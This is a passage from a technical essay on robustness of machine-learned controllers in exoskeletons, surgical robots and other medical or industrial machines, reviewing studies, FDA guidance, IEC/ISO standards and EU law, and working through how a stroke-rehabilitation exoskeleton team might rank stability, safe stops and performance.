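| Walking at 1.25 m/s | 2.91 | 2.19 | 24.3% | 19.9 to 30.8% |
| Running at 2 m/s | 8.25 | 7.19 | 13.1% | 7.6 to 20.8% |
| Climbing 65 steps a minute | 5.54 | 4.66 | 15.4% | 8.7 to 25.7% |

Every participant saved energy, at body weights ranging from 45 to 109 kg. This is good evidence that performance holds across different wearers who are young and healthy. But only men took part in the running and stair tests, and nine of the eleven participants had used an exoskeleton before. The assisted bouts in the table add up to two hours, which is too little time to reveal a rare fault.

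Energy use is also a poor indicator of coupled stability. When one participant walked, ran and climbed stairs in a single trial, the energy flowing back into the exoskeleton averaged 3.47 percent of the work it delivered per stride, so the device is far from passive. Its wearers stayed upright, but they were healthy and could probably have resisted a badly timed push. A patient with weak legs may not be able to.

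Luo, Jiang and colleagues state that the controller is "not directly applicable" to people with gait impairments or amputations. For example, if the hip's range of motion differs by more than 50 percent from the simulated reference, the controller's fallback mode sets the assistance to zero and leaves the wearer in full control. If the reference hip swings through 40 degrees and a stroke patient's stiff hip through 18, the difference is 55 percent, so the device would give this patient no assistance.

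### Virtual patients

Some of the same researchers had already simulated patients in *Robust walking control of a lower limb rehabilitation exoskeleton* (Luo, Androwis and colleagues, 2023). That study modelled a much stronger machine, a 20.4 kg frame with powered hips, knees and ankles that is meant to carry a person without crutches. The controller receives only the frame's joint angles and speeds, its own recent commands, and the next few poses of a reference walk, so it must handle the effects of the wearer's muscles without measuring them.

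The study tested four virtual wearers: one fully paralysed, one healthy, one with every muscle at half strength, and one with weakness on the left side, as after a stroke. Each test consisted of 100 walks of 40 gait cycles each, with the frame's mass, friction, motor accuracy and delays drawn from wider ranges than in training.

A controller trained only with the paralysed wearer succeeded in fewer than 40 percent of walks with the weakened wearer, and in none with the healthy wearer or the wearer affected on one side. It handled healthy muscles worse than no muscle activity because its training had never included a leg that moved by itself. When training also varied muscle strength at random, the success rate was high for all four wearers. This kind of domain randomisation targets differences between patients, which varying only the frame's properties would have missed.

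Success in these tests meant not falling, but the quality of the gait varied. Luo, Androwis and colleagues calculated the ratio of average joint angles between the right and left legs, where 1 indicates symmetry. For the hip, the ratio was 0.92 with the healthy wearer but 1.49 with the wearer affected on one side. The knees also bend more in the reference walk than in normal walking, because this makes the frame more stable. A therapist who wants a patient to relearn a natural gait might not accept the extra bend.

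The virtual wearers were also trained to cooperate. A separate network controlled their movements, and its reward rose as the forces in the straps fell, so they learned to move with the frame. None of them panicked or resisted. The simulations covered weakness and paralysis, but left spasticity, the abnormal muscle activity behind many spasms, to later work. They provide much stronger evidence about variation between patients than about a patient who changes in the middle of a step.

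Evidence from real patients is scarcer. In 2024 the team behind the hip exoskeleton was in the early stages of testing its method with older adults and people with cerebral palsy, according to the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*. Newer projects aim to help stroke patients but still depend heavily on simulation. *Pathology-Informed Personalized Exoskeleton Assistance for Post-Stroke Gait Rehabilitation via Simulation-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* alters recordings of healthy gaits to resemble patients' gaits, trains a network on them, and adjusts only the last part of the network using a few clinical samples. This addresses the shortage of patient data, but so few samples cannot also cover fatigue and spasm.

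*Adaptive Control of Lower-Limb Assistive Exoskeleton for Rehabilitation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Foroutannia, Mohammadian and Munasinghe, 2026) puts patient-specific parameters into a simulator and combines learning with impedance control, which makes a joint behave like a chosen spring and damper. This combination is promising because a fixed spring and damper are passive apart from the effects of sampling. Passivity is no longer guaranteed if a learned controller changes the stiffness freely, because raising the stiffness while the leg is away from its resting position adds energy, as a spasm does.

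### Removing a gallbladder

Surgical robots also touch patients, but coupled stability is usually easier for them because the patient is under anaesthesia and doesn't push back, and most of the tissue is soft. If the yielding robot held tissue with a stiffness of 100 N/m, the deviation would shrink by a tenth at every step. But organs differ in shape and colour, move when touched, and cannot be restored after a wrong cut. A surgical robot therefore needs, above all, to recover when the anatomy is unfamiliar and to keep its mistakes from damaging tissue.

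*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for the phase of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the tubes that attach the organ. The system controls a da Vinci, a widely used surgical robot that a surgeon normally operates by hand. The phase has 17 steps, such as grabbing the gallbladder and placing the second clip on the left tube, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work.

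The system has two levels. Every three seconds, a planner receives the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, and chooses the next step. It also decides whether the robot has made an error and, if so, picks one of 18 corrections, such as moving the right arm to the right. A second network turns the step or the correction into about two seconds of motion.

Both networks learned by imitation, and their training data covered self-induced shift. According to the team's *SRT-H* project page, operators recorded about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, they deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same surgical phase, also includes recovery manoeuvres.

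The researchers then tested the system on eight gallbladders it had not seen, all already removed from pigs. It completed every step on all eight without human correction, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools. In recorded examples, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once or overshot its target, or the grasping tool missed the gallbladder. The planner corrected the mistake in each of these examples.

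The planner chose the right next step 97 percent of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95 percent of the time, but it picked the right correction only 70 percent of the time. This can still be enough, because the planner chooses again three seconds later. If errors were independent, it would choose wrongly three times in a row in 2.7 percent of cases, but the same confusing image may well produce the same wrong answer each time. Later attempts also can't undo an irreversible error, such as cutting the wrong tube.

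With only eight successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent per gallbladder, at 95 percent confidence. Even a low failure rate per step adds up over an operation. If each step failed 2 percent of the time, 29 percent of operations would contain a failure, yet there would still be about a 6 percent chance of eight perfect operations in a row.

The team also used red dye to imitate blood, an appearance absent from training. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the team moved the robot's starting position too. The system still worked. The dye tests only a sensor shift, whereas real bleeding also fills the space, hides the tubes and gets worse while the robot decides what to do. Removed organs don't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and tests on them can't reveal a hidden injury to a neighbouring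 organ that would become apparent only days later.

A comparison with a surgeon is limited in a similar way, because the robot and the surgeon both used instruments modified not to clip or cut, so that they could work on the same tissue. The robot moved more smoothly but took about 41 percent longer.

### From removed organs to live animals

Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* describes an earlier surgical robot, a 2022 version of STAR, that had already operated on four live pigs. It needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, so its success didn't depend on a learned response to new anatomy.

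A separate group in Seoul has since tested a learned policy on live tissue. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a policy on these recordings and ran it on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an instrument that cuts with electric current.

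The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, in 34, 17 and 15 seconds. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward position, and a joint-limit check stopped the arm before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation. In two of the three successful operations, two of the six measured instrument positions at handover were outside the range of the demonstrations, so the policy tolerated some shift, though it controlled the instruments for only 66 seconds in total.

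The surgeon also told the policy which phase of the operation it was in. A network was supposed to infer this from the video, but with the endoscope used on the live animals it agreed with the surgeon only 25 percent of the time. The gallbladder system made this kind of high-level decision by itself, but it worked on removed organs, which are easier to operate on than the live tissue in the rabbit study. Neither study supports the claim that a learned robot can both choose its steps and carry them out in a living body.

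Yee and colleagues also tested whether cadaver data help, by training the policy for live animals with and without a first stage on 533 cadaver demonstrations. The cadaver stage reduced prediction error by about 14 percent when they used a quarter of the live data, but by only about 1 percent when they used all of it. Both versions passed the same acceptance checks throughout. The experiment suggests that cadaver data add little once enough live data are available. It does not establish their broader conclusion, that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue, because they did not try a policy trained only on cadavers in a live animal.

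Their choice of policy is a warning about how to test such systems. They compared 31 designs in a simulator and counted a run as a violation if an instrument strayed more than 10 mm from the port through which it enters the body. In one comparison, they varied how many layers, or blocks, of a pretrained vision network they retrained, and ran each version 16 times.

| Blocks retrained | Error in predicting the surgeon's actions | Runs with a violation | Runs that reached and grasped the tissue without a violation |
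|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

The version that best predicted the surgeon's recorded actions was the most dangerous in the closed loop. Prediction error on the recordings also failed to reveal a timing fault, in which the depth sensor's readings arrived about a third of a second later than the angle readings. Without a correction, the policy lifted the appendix in 19 percent of runs instead of 81 percent, although its prediction error was slightly lower. A low violation rate can also mislead. A general medical robot model violated the limit in only 12 percent of runs, but it never closed the robot's jaws on the tissue.

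### Limits on tissue damage

In the live rabbits, separate checks limited what the policy could do. An instrument has to pivot where it passes through the abdominal wall, because sideways movement there can tear the wall. The system would abort if the shaft moved more than 5 mm from that point. Under the policy's control, the shaft never moved more than 0.84 mm, which left a safety margin of at least 4.16 mm.

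The cutting current could flow only if five conditions were met: the policy's output exceeded a threshold, the policy requested the current twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's interlock permitted it. The jaws were closed in all 108 recorded samples in which the policy applied current.

These checks make a stray burst of current unlikely, but they don't identify the tissue between the jaws. If the policy mistook a loop of bowel for the appendix and closed firmly on it, the action would satisfy both the position limit and the jaw check, and the surgeon would have to notice the mistake in time to prevent the burn.

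## Which meaning do regulators and standards ask for?

Regulators and standards call for different kinds of robustness in different machines. American guidance on machines that deliver drugs or oxygen calls for stability and good performance across patients. The standard for factory robots focuses on stops, speed limits and safe distances. European law on AI uses the word "robustness" itself, but leaves each manufacturer to work out how much is enough.

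### Machines that adjust a patient's treatment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before manufacturers may sell them. Its *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in a patient's body and adjust the treatment automatically. Examples are insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose, anaesthesia machines that respond to brain activity, and ventilators that respond to blood oxygen. The guidance uses "should" for recommendations, which are not legally binding, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the regulations.

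The FDA wants the controller to meet clinical targets while the whole system stays stable and robust across the variation and uncertainty that the manufacturer expects. Its guidance defines eleven terms, including fallback mode and automation bias, but not robustness. The clinical targets are more definite and include response time, usually the time a measurement takes to cover 90 percent of a change, and overshoot, how far the measurement goes past its final value.

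Stability alone would not meet these targets, as an invented example shows. A pump infuses a drug that raises blood pressure, and at each step the controller corrects half of the remaining deviation in a typical patient. In a patient who is g times as sensitive to the drug, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.5g, as with the arm's joint earlier, so the loop is stable for any g between 0 and 4. But limiting overshoot to 25 percent of the requested change requires g to be at most 2.5, and completing 90 percent of that change within nine steps requires g to be at least 0.45. With g = 3.5, the loop would be stable, but the pressure would overshoot by 75 percent.

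The manufacturer has to find out how much g varies. FDA distinguishes variability between patients from variability within one patient over time, for example as a disease progresses or with the time of day. It also lists disturbances such as meals, other drugs and a change of position. The ranges should reflect both normal and worst-case conditions in the intended patients, and the clinical literature is one source for them.

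Gain and phase margins appear in the guidance only once, as an example of an analysis that suits linear processes. A manufacturer who relies on such an analysis should explain how its simplifications affect the results and how the safety mechanisms and fallback modes make up for them. A good margin is therefore supporting evidence. For a neural network, it would hold only near one operating point.

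Much of the other evidence can come from simulation. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* describes a typical procedure in which engineers build a model of the patient, vary its parameters over a wide range to create many synthetic patients, and run the controller on each. According to FDA, the model used for testing will generally differ from the one used for design. Testing a controller only on its design model cannot show how sensitive the controller is to that model's errors. Manufacturers should also compare the model's predictions with data not used to build it.

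The FDA also suggests limits on the treatment, which correspond to the safety-margin sense of robustness. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21 percent oxygen. The FDA also suggests limiting the total dose, including any drug the body has not yet responded to. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 8 mmol/L and should stay above 4, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 2. If three units have yet to act, glucose will fall to 2, even though the current reading is still above the limit. The dose limit accounts for this pending insulin in the same way that a barrier function accounts for an arm's braking distance.

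FDA recommends fallback modes but does not require them. If a sensor comes loose, for instance, the pump can alert the staff and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined rate, because stopping a drug the patient depends on could be worse. The design should allow for the time a person needs to react and take over.

The guidance also warns that good control can hide a patient's decline. If a patient's lungs are failing, a ventilator can keep the oxygen reading steady by supplying more and more oxygen. The low-oxygen alarm then doesn't sound, and staff may not notice that the patient is getting worse. FDA therefore recommends showing users how much treatment the device is giving and has given. A control loop that tolerates more variation can hide such a decline for longer.

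The FDA's final guidance on physiologic closed-loop control gives more attention to sensor faults than the draft did. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the agency added calibration drift to the list of sensor risks at GE's request and sensor failure at Medtronic's.

FDA states that the guidance is not intended to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and invites manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency. It still asks them to describe the model, the training process and how they divided the data between training and testing. They should also explain how the patients and methods used to develop and test the algorithm represent the intended patients and use. Representative data make a distribution shift less likely, but they don't show what the controller does when a shift occurs. The recommended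 worst-case tests, which also apply to learned controllers, address that.

### The standard behind the guidance

FDA relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment. The first edition (IEC, 2007) applies to many types of closed-loop controllers, explicitly including neural networks. According to its introduction, classical methods of validating software can be insufficient to ensure acceptable risk under all clinical conditions.

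The final draft of an amendment to an IEC standard (IEC, 2020) requires manufacturers claiming compliance to characterise the limits and ranges of the patient's response, both between patients and within the same patient. If practicable, they must also build a mathematical model of the patient, justify it and describe its uncertainty. Without a model, they must justify every assumption about how patients respond.

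Assessors check compliance with this clause by inspecting the risk management file, where the manufacturer records hazards and what it did about them. The clause sets no minimum range of patient variation, so a manufacturer could pass with a narrow range if it defended that choice well, but would fail if it had never considered how much patients vary.

The standard also covers fewer devices than its title suggests. In the examples that accompany the amendment, it does not cover a pump that only stops an opioid infusion when the patient's breathing slows too much, unless the pump also restarts the infusion by itself. Nor does it cover a ventilator that regulates the pressure in its own tubes, because the ventilator does not measure that pressure in the patient.

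This boundary is hard to apply to exoskeletons. The simulated walking frame described earlier follows a reference walk using the angles of its own joints, which nearly match those of the patient's hips and knees.

### Surgical robots and exoskeletons

Robots that treat patients have their own standards. One of them, IEC 80601-2-78 (IEC, 2020, European edition), covers robots that support, train or assess the movement of patients with an impairment by physically interacting with them. It includes many exoskeletons but excludes artificial limbs, electric wheelchairs and personal care robots. Coverage also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a hip exoskeleton would be covered if sold for stroke rehabilitation but not if sold to healthy hikers.

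The standard adds an overview of stopping procedures, a list of potential "essential performance" items, and guidance on how patient, operator and robot can share control. Essential performance, a term from IEC's general standard for medical equipment, means a clinical function that creates an unacceptable risk if it degrades beyond limits that, again, the manufacturer specifies. This has the form of a robustness claim, since it states a property and its tolerance. For robots with physiologic closed-loop controllers, another clause applies IEC 60601-1-10, which requires characterising how patients vary.

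The corresponding standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77. Its European edition (IEC, 2021) likewise lists essential performance requirements and describes stopping functions. One annex gives equations for a robot's stopping performance and for minimum distances, similar to those used for factory robots. Another describes a test of whether the robot tolerates electrical interference from high-frequency surgical equipment. This interference is a disturbance in the control engineer's sense, and a robot that cuts tissue with electric current would itself produce it.

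The surgical standard has no clause on physiologic closed-loop controllers and does not list IEC 60601-1-10 among its normative references. These omissions make sense for a robot such as the da Vinci in ordinary use, where the surgeon watches the tissue and decides each movement. They make less sense when a neural network makes those decisions, as in the gallbladder experiments. Neither standard's table of contents has a heading for learned control.

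Both may change soon. IEC (2026) has a draft of a new edition for surgical robots, and IEC (2026) has one for rehabilitation robots.

### Safety functions in a factory

ISO 10218:2025, the standard for industrial robots, is organised around safety functions. These are functions whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as an emergency stop, a speed limit or a monitored distance from people. The robot's maker or installer must show that each function is reliable enough.

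A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, grades this reliability in performance levels. Level d, which is common for functions that protect people from industrial robots, requires an average of fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. At that limit, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year has a 0.2 percent chance of such a failure each year.

To show by testing one robot that the dangerous failure rate is below one in a million per hour, with 95 percent confidence, engineers would have to run it for about 3 million hours, or more than 340 years, without a dangerous failure. They instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and from features such as a second channel that takes over if the first one fails. They must also control design errors through a disciplined development process.

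This method doesn't suit a neural network that fails to detect a worker. None of its components has broken, so there is no component failure rate to look up, and the network's error rate depends on what the people it has to detect look like.

Engineers therefore commonly keep the learned controller outside the safety functions. The network outputs movement commands, and a separate safety controller measures the robot's speed and position. Like a safety filter, the safety controller can override the network, in this case by cutting the power. The standard then barely covers whether the network still works under different lighting or with a new batch of parts, because that is a matter of production quality.

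Keeping a learned component separate from the safety functions protects people only from the hazards identified in the risk assessment. A robot can stay within its speed limit and still drop a heavy part or swing a hot soldering iron towards someone's hand, so the assessment has to cover what the robot holds. A learned component that performs a safety function has to meet the requirements for that function. This would include the uncertified monitor on the motor line, which determined when the robot stopped for a person.

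### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes much the same distinction. It has a category for components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". An independent body must assess these components before sale, whereas manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves. A learned monitor that stops a robot could fall into this category, but a learned controller that only solders cables would not if other components keep people safe.

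The phrase clearly covers a monitor that keeps learning after it is installed in the factory. It may not cover a network whose weights the manufacturer froze before sale, although such a network can be just as wrong about an unfamiliar scene.

The regulation also limits what learning may change. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. A machine with self-evolving control must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, which amounts to a requirement to stay inside a safe set. The regulation doesn't specify the size of that space or the disturbances under which the machine must stay within it.

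### Robustness in the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from interaction with people. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

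Article 15's meaning of robustness is closest to the machine learning sense, in which performance persists when conditions change. The article doesn't mention control-loop stability, though an unstable machine would be unlikely to perform consistently. It does address one kind of shift that a system causes itself. If a system keeps learning after sale, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

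Deliberate perturbations come under cybersecurity instead. The article lists manipulated training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause model errors. A printed pattern that confuses a robot's camera is therefore a security problem if an attacker put it there and a robustness problem if it happens to be on a worker's shirt, even though the network may fail in the same way.

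The Act applies these duties to AI in a regulated product if the AI is either a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs an independent assessment. The 2024 text listed machinery and medical devices among such products. The amended list determines whether Article 15 applies to a machine directly or only through the law for that type of product.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the start of the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

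One reason for the delay was slow progress on harmonised standards, which are European standards that translate a law into technical requirements. Following one is voluntary, but once the EU has published its reference in the Official Journal, a manufacturer that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. Without such a standard, a manufacturer has to make its own case that its level of robustness is appropriate.

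### The international definition and its measurements

ISO/IEC 22989, the joint ISO and IEC vocabulary for AI, defines robustness as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". No machine meets this definition if "any circumstances" is taken literally. For example, a robot arm that relies on a camera may work at both 200 lux and 1,000 lux, but it will fail in complete darkness.

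The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to measure the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 sorts the methods into three kinds: statistical methods estimate performance from test data, formal methods prove a property over a whole set of inputs, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods. It covers properties including stability, but uses the word differently from control theory, to mean the extent to which a network's output stays the same while its input varies within a stated region.

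A controller has to respond to small changes in its measurements, so this can be the opposite of what an engineer wants. If a joint's deviation grows by 10 percent per step without control, a controller that commands −0.05 times the deviation looks very stable by the standard's definition, yet the deviation still grows by 5 percent per step.

Reachability, another property in the second part, suits controllers better. It describes which states a system can reach over many steps when a network acts in a modelled environment. An engineer can use it to check whether an arm could ever leave its safe set, provided the model of the arm is correct.

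### Are these definitions too loose to test?

The table compares how the main texts treat the four parts of a robustness claim. "Open" means that the text leaves that part to the manufacturer or does not address it.

| Text | Property kept | Variation | Size of variation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Clinical targets, stability, limits on treatment | Patients, disturbances, device faults | Open, but based on normal and worst-case conditions | Simulation, bench, animal or clinical tests; required confidence open |
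| IEC 60601-1-10 | The response that the manufacturer specifies | Differences between patients and within one patient, disturbances | Open, but the manufacturer must state and justify it | Inspection of the manufacturer's records and tests |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Safety functions work when needed | Mainly faults in the control system | Partly fixed, by rules on which faults to tolerate | Calculated failure rates and checks on the design |
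| Machinery Regulation | The machine stays within its task and movement space | Faults, outside influences, learning | Open | Independent assessment of learned safety functions |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate, consistent performance | Errors, faults, inconsistencies, attacks | Open | Tests against thresholds set in advance; their level open |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Open | Open |

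Critics can fairly complain that a laboratory cannot test a controller under "any circumstances" or verify that it is "as resilient as possible". Freiesleben and Grote's argument against a universal domain applies to the ISO/IEC definition, since every model does worse under some conditions. Two manufacturers could also test the same controller over very different ranges of conditions and both call it robust.

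The usual reply is that no general text could supply the numbers, because the relevant variation depends on the product, such as patient sensitivity for an insulin pump or room lighting for a welding robot. The manufacturer knows the intended use, so it has to define the property, the variation and its size through risk analysis. FDA takes this position when it asks manufacturers to determine and justify which of its considerations apply to their device. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has set beforehand.

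The reply is convincing about who should propose the numbers, but a manufacturer also has an interest in choosing a range that its controller can pass, so it matters whether a reviewer can challenge the choice. The yielding robot from the earlier example becomes unstable when the patient's leg is stiffer than 2,000 newtons per metre. Its manufacturer could state a range of up to 1,500, test the controller thoroughly within it and report the results honestly. To object, the reviewer would have to know that a spasm can push the stiffness to 2,500. FDA's advice to derive ranges from worst-case clinical conditions gives the reviewer grounds to ask about spasms, while Article 15's demand for an "appropriate" level gives much weaker grounds.

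## How does an application decide which meaning comes first?

Engineers can't maximize every kind of robustness in a controller, because improving each kind uses the same limited data, test time, motor power and computing speed. Data on failures matter most but are the scarcest. According to Bagchi and colleagues, data from cyber-physical systems are expensive to collect and label, and they include few failures and almost no catastrophic ones.

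A simple rule shows how far test time goes. If a machine fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A team that can run 600 trials and uses them all to test one property can therefore bound that failure rate at about 0.5 percent if it sees no failures. If the team has to divide the trials equally among pushes, unfamiliar conditions and close approaches to a person, 200 trials of each without a failure bound each rate at only about 1.5 percent.

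Motor torque and computing speed are also limited. If a motor can deliver 18 N·m and uses 15 to assist a leg, it has 3 left to correct a stumble. A larger network may handle more situations, but it takes longer to compute each command, and the delay reduces the stability margin. Tuning can improve robustness in one sense while reducing it in another. For example, a higher gain helped the one-state machine withstand disturbances but made it less tolerant of changes in motor strength.

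### Five questions about the application

The procedure below is an original synthesis, not a published method. A team can work through it before choosing a learning algorithm.

1. **Which harm matters most?** The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, so a rare fall can outweigh a daily nuisance.
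2. **Which variation can nobody exclude?** A factory can fix its lighting, but a clinic can't forbid muscle spasms.
3. **Does a safe stop exist?** This is a state that the machine can reach from any point in its task and then hold without hurting anyone.
4. **How fast does harm follow an error?** The time available has to exceed the time needed to detect the error and respond.
5. **What evidence can the team gather?** Some failures are cheap to provoke a thousand times, and others would injure a patient the first time.

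The existence of a safe stop usually decides the order of priorities, and the speed of harm determines whether the stop is usable.

### What a safe stop changes

A factory arm can usually stop, so a separate monitor can maintain the safety margin while the team judges the learned controller on yield, the share of products made correctly. Safety still comes first for the station as a whole, but the learned controller's main task is to perform well when conditions change.

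*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) allows for this division of labour. AMLAS is a University of York method for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. The guidance notes that the learned component may need less proof of safety when a component without machine learning provides a backup.

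The stop has to suit the whole task. An arm that freezes while its soldering iron touches a cable will burn the cable, so the monitor may have to lift the iron first. For some machines, stopping isn't the safest response. In York's system-level *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to define a "minimum risk strategy" for a machine that leaves its intended conditions. A drone blown out to sea may have nowhere to land. A submersible that sinks too deep should rise again, and a satellite that loses contact can turn its solar panels to the sun and listen for commands.

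An exoskeleton in mid-stride is closer to the drone. If its motors go limp while one leg carries the wearer's weight, that leg may buckle. If they lock the knee of the swinging leg, the wearer may trip. The controller, and any fallback that takes over from it, therefore has to keep the loop stable until both feet are on the floor.

There is little time for a person to step in. Treat the wearer as a rigid body whose centre of mass is 1 m above the ankles. Without any correction, a lean θ₀ grows as

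θ(t) = θ₀·cosh(t·√(g/l)), with l = 1 m and g = 9.81 m/s².

By this calculation, a lean of 2 degrees reaches 15 degrees in about 0.86 seconds. Hawkins and colleagues report in SACE that drivers have needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. A therapist with both hands on the patient will react much faster, but a plan that relies on someone noticing an alarm and taking control will fail.

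### A walking exoskeleton for stroke patients

One hypothetical example is an exoskeleton with powered hips and knees. Stroke patients use it to practise walking on a level clinic floor, with a therapist beside them and no harness.

The worst likely harm is a fall, followed by an injury from forcing a stiff knee past its range. Poor assistance, which wastes a training session, matters least. The clinic can exclude stairs, wet floors and patients whose joints barely move, but not differences in leg stiffness, fatigue, reflexes or spasms, because these come with the condition it treats.

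In mid-stride, the nearest safe stop is a supported stand with both feet on the floor, perhaps half a stride away, and a fall can develop in under a second. Stability while connected to the patient therefore comes first, and it has to last through the transition to standing. The limits on joint angle and torque come second. Mechanical end stops and a torque limiter can do much to enforce these limits without cutting the power that holds the patient up. Good assistance for unfamiliar patients comes third.

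The evidence has to come from several places. Nobody can ethically provoke spasms until a patient falls, but engineers can attach the frame to a motorised dummy leg and stiffen the leg suddenly, thousands of times. They can also prove stability for a mathematical model of the leg, which is easier if the network only adjusts a fixed passive controller within an energy budget. Trials with healthy wearers, and then with patients, can show whether the assistance works.

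Counting steps overstates the evidence from patient trials. If 30 patients take 1,000 steps each without a fall, the 3/n rule bounds the risk of a fall at 0.01 percent per step, provided the 30,000 steps are independent. But if the danger depends mainly on the patient's reflexes, there are only 30 independent trials, and as many as 10 percent of patients could still be at risk.

The resulting claim applies to adults who have had a stroke and meet entry criteria E, while they walk on a level floor at up to v metres per second with a therapist beside them. The team must set E and v before testing.

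| Priority | Property kept | Variation and its size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stability | After a push of up to J newton-seconds, every joint returns to within d degrees of its planned path within T seconds | Leg stiffness from K_min to K_max, changing in as little as t_c seconds; reflexes of strength up to R, delayed by up to τ seconds | Proof for leg model M, and N₁ trials on a dummy leg without a failure |
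| 1. Controlled stop | From any point in the stride, the frame reaches a supported stand within T_stop seconds and holds it for T_hold seconds | The same, plus the loss of any one sensor | N₂ trials without a failure, on the dummy leg and with healthy wearers |
| 2. Safety margin | Each joint stays at least m degrees inside the range that the therapist measured, with torque below Q | The same, plus straps up to s centimetres out of place | Calculated hardware failure rate below λ per hour |
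| 3. Performance under shift | At least a fraction q of steps clear the floor by c centimetres | Patients absent from the training data, and fatigue over L minutes | Results from N₃ patients, reported for each patient |

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the clinic adds an overhead harness that can carry the patient's full weight. Cutting the power no longer causes a fall, so it is now a safe way to stop. Joint injury becomes the worst likely harm. A separate monitor can enforce the joint limits, and the team can spend more effort on assistance for unfamiliar patients. The claim no longer has to include the supported stand, but it must now include a limit on how quickly the monitor has to cut the power.

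That limit can be strict. In the earlier example of a robot that yields to a stiff leg, each step multiplied the deviation by −1.5. At 100 steps a second, a deviation of 2 mm would exceed 50 mm after eight steps, or 0.08 seconds, if the motor could keep up. So the controller still needs to be stable enough to give the monitor time to act.

The harness also makes trials safer, so the team can run more of them and include harsher disturbances. But a harness that bears weight and steadies the body changes the plant, so trials with it are weak evidence about walking without it.

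If the original exoskeleton is used at the patient's home without the harness, stability remains the first priority, but over a wider range of conditions. The robustness claim must now cover rugs, door sills and badly fastened straps, and it can no longer assume that a therapist is present. The controlled stop has to end in a position that the patient can get out of without help, such as sitting in a chair. The developer could respond with what SACE calls a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions in which the machine will operate. For instance, the exoskeleton might walk only slowly, on level floors and with a walking frame.

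The permitted failure rate must also be lower at home. A patient who takes 500 steps per session, twice a week for six weeks, takes 6,000 steps. At one fall per 100,000 steps, that is an average of 0.06 falls. At home, 2,000 steps a day for a year is 730,000 steps, or an average of more than seven falls at the same rate. To keep the expected number of falls at 0.06, the rate per step must be about 120 times lower, and by the 3/n rule the team needs about 120 times as many failure-free trials to show it.

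Finally, if the machine stays in the clinic but is offered to people with complete spinal cord injuries, the order of priorities stays the same and the numbers change. These patients can't use their legs to catch themselves, and many can't feel a strap cutting into the skin, so the claim also needs a limit on strap pressure. If their leg stiffness and reflexes fall within the original ranges, the stability proof may still apply. The trial results from stroke patients are harder to apply, because they bound the failure rate only for people like those who took part.

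### How AMLAS derives its requirements

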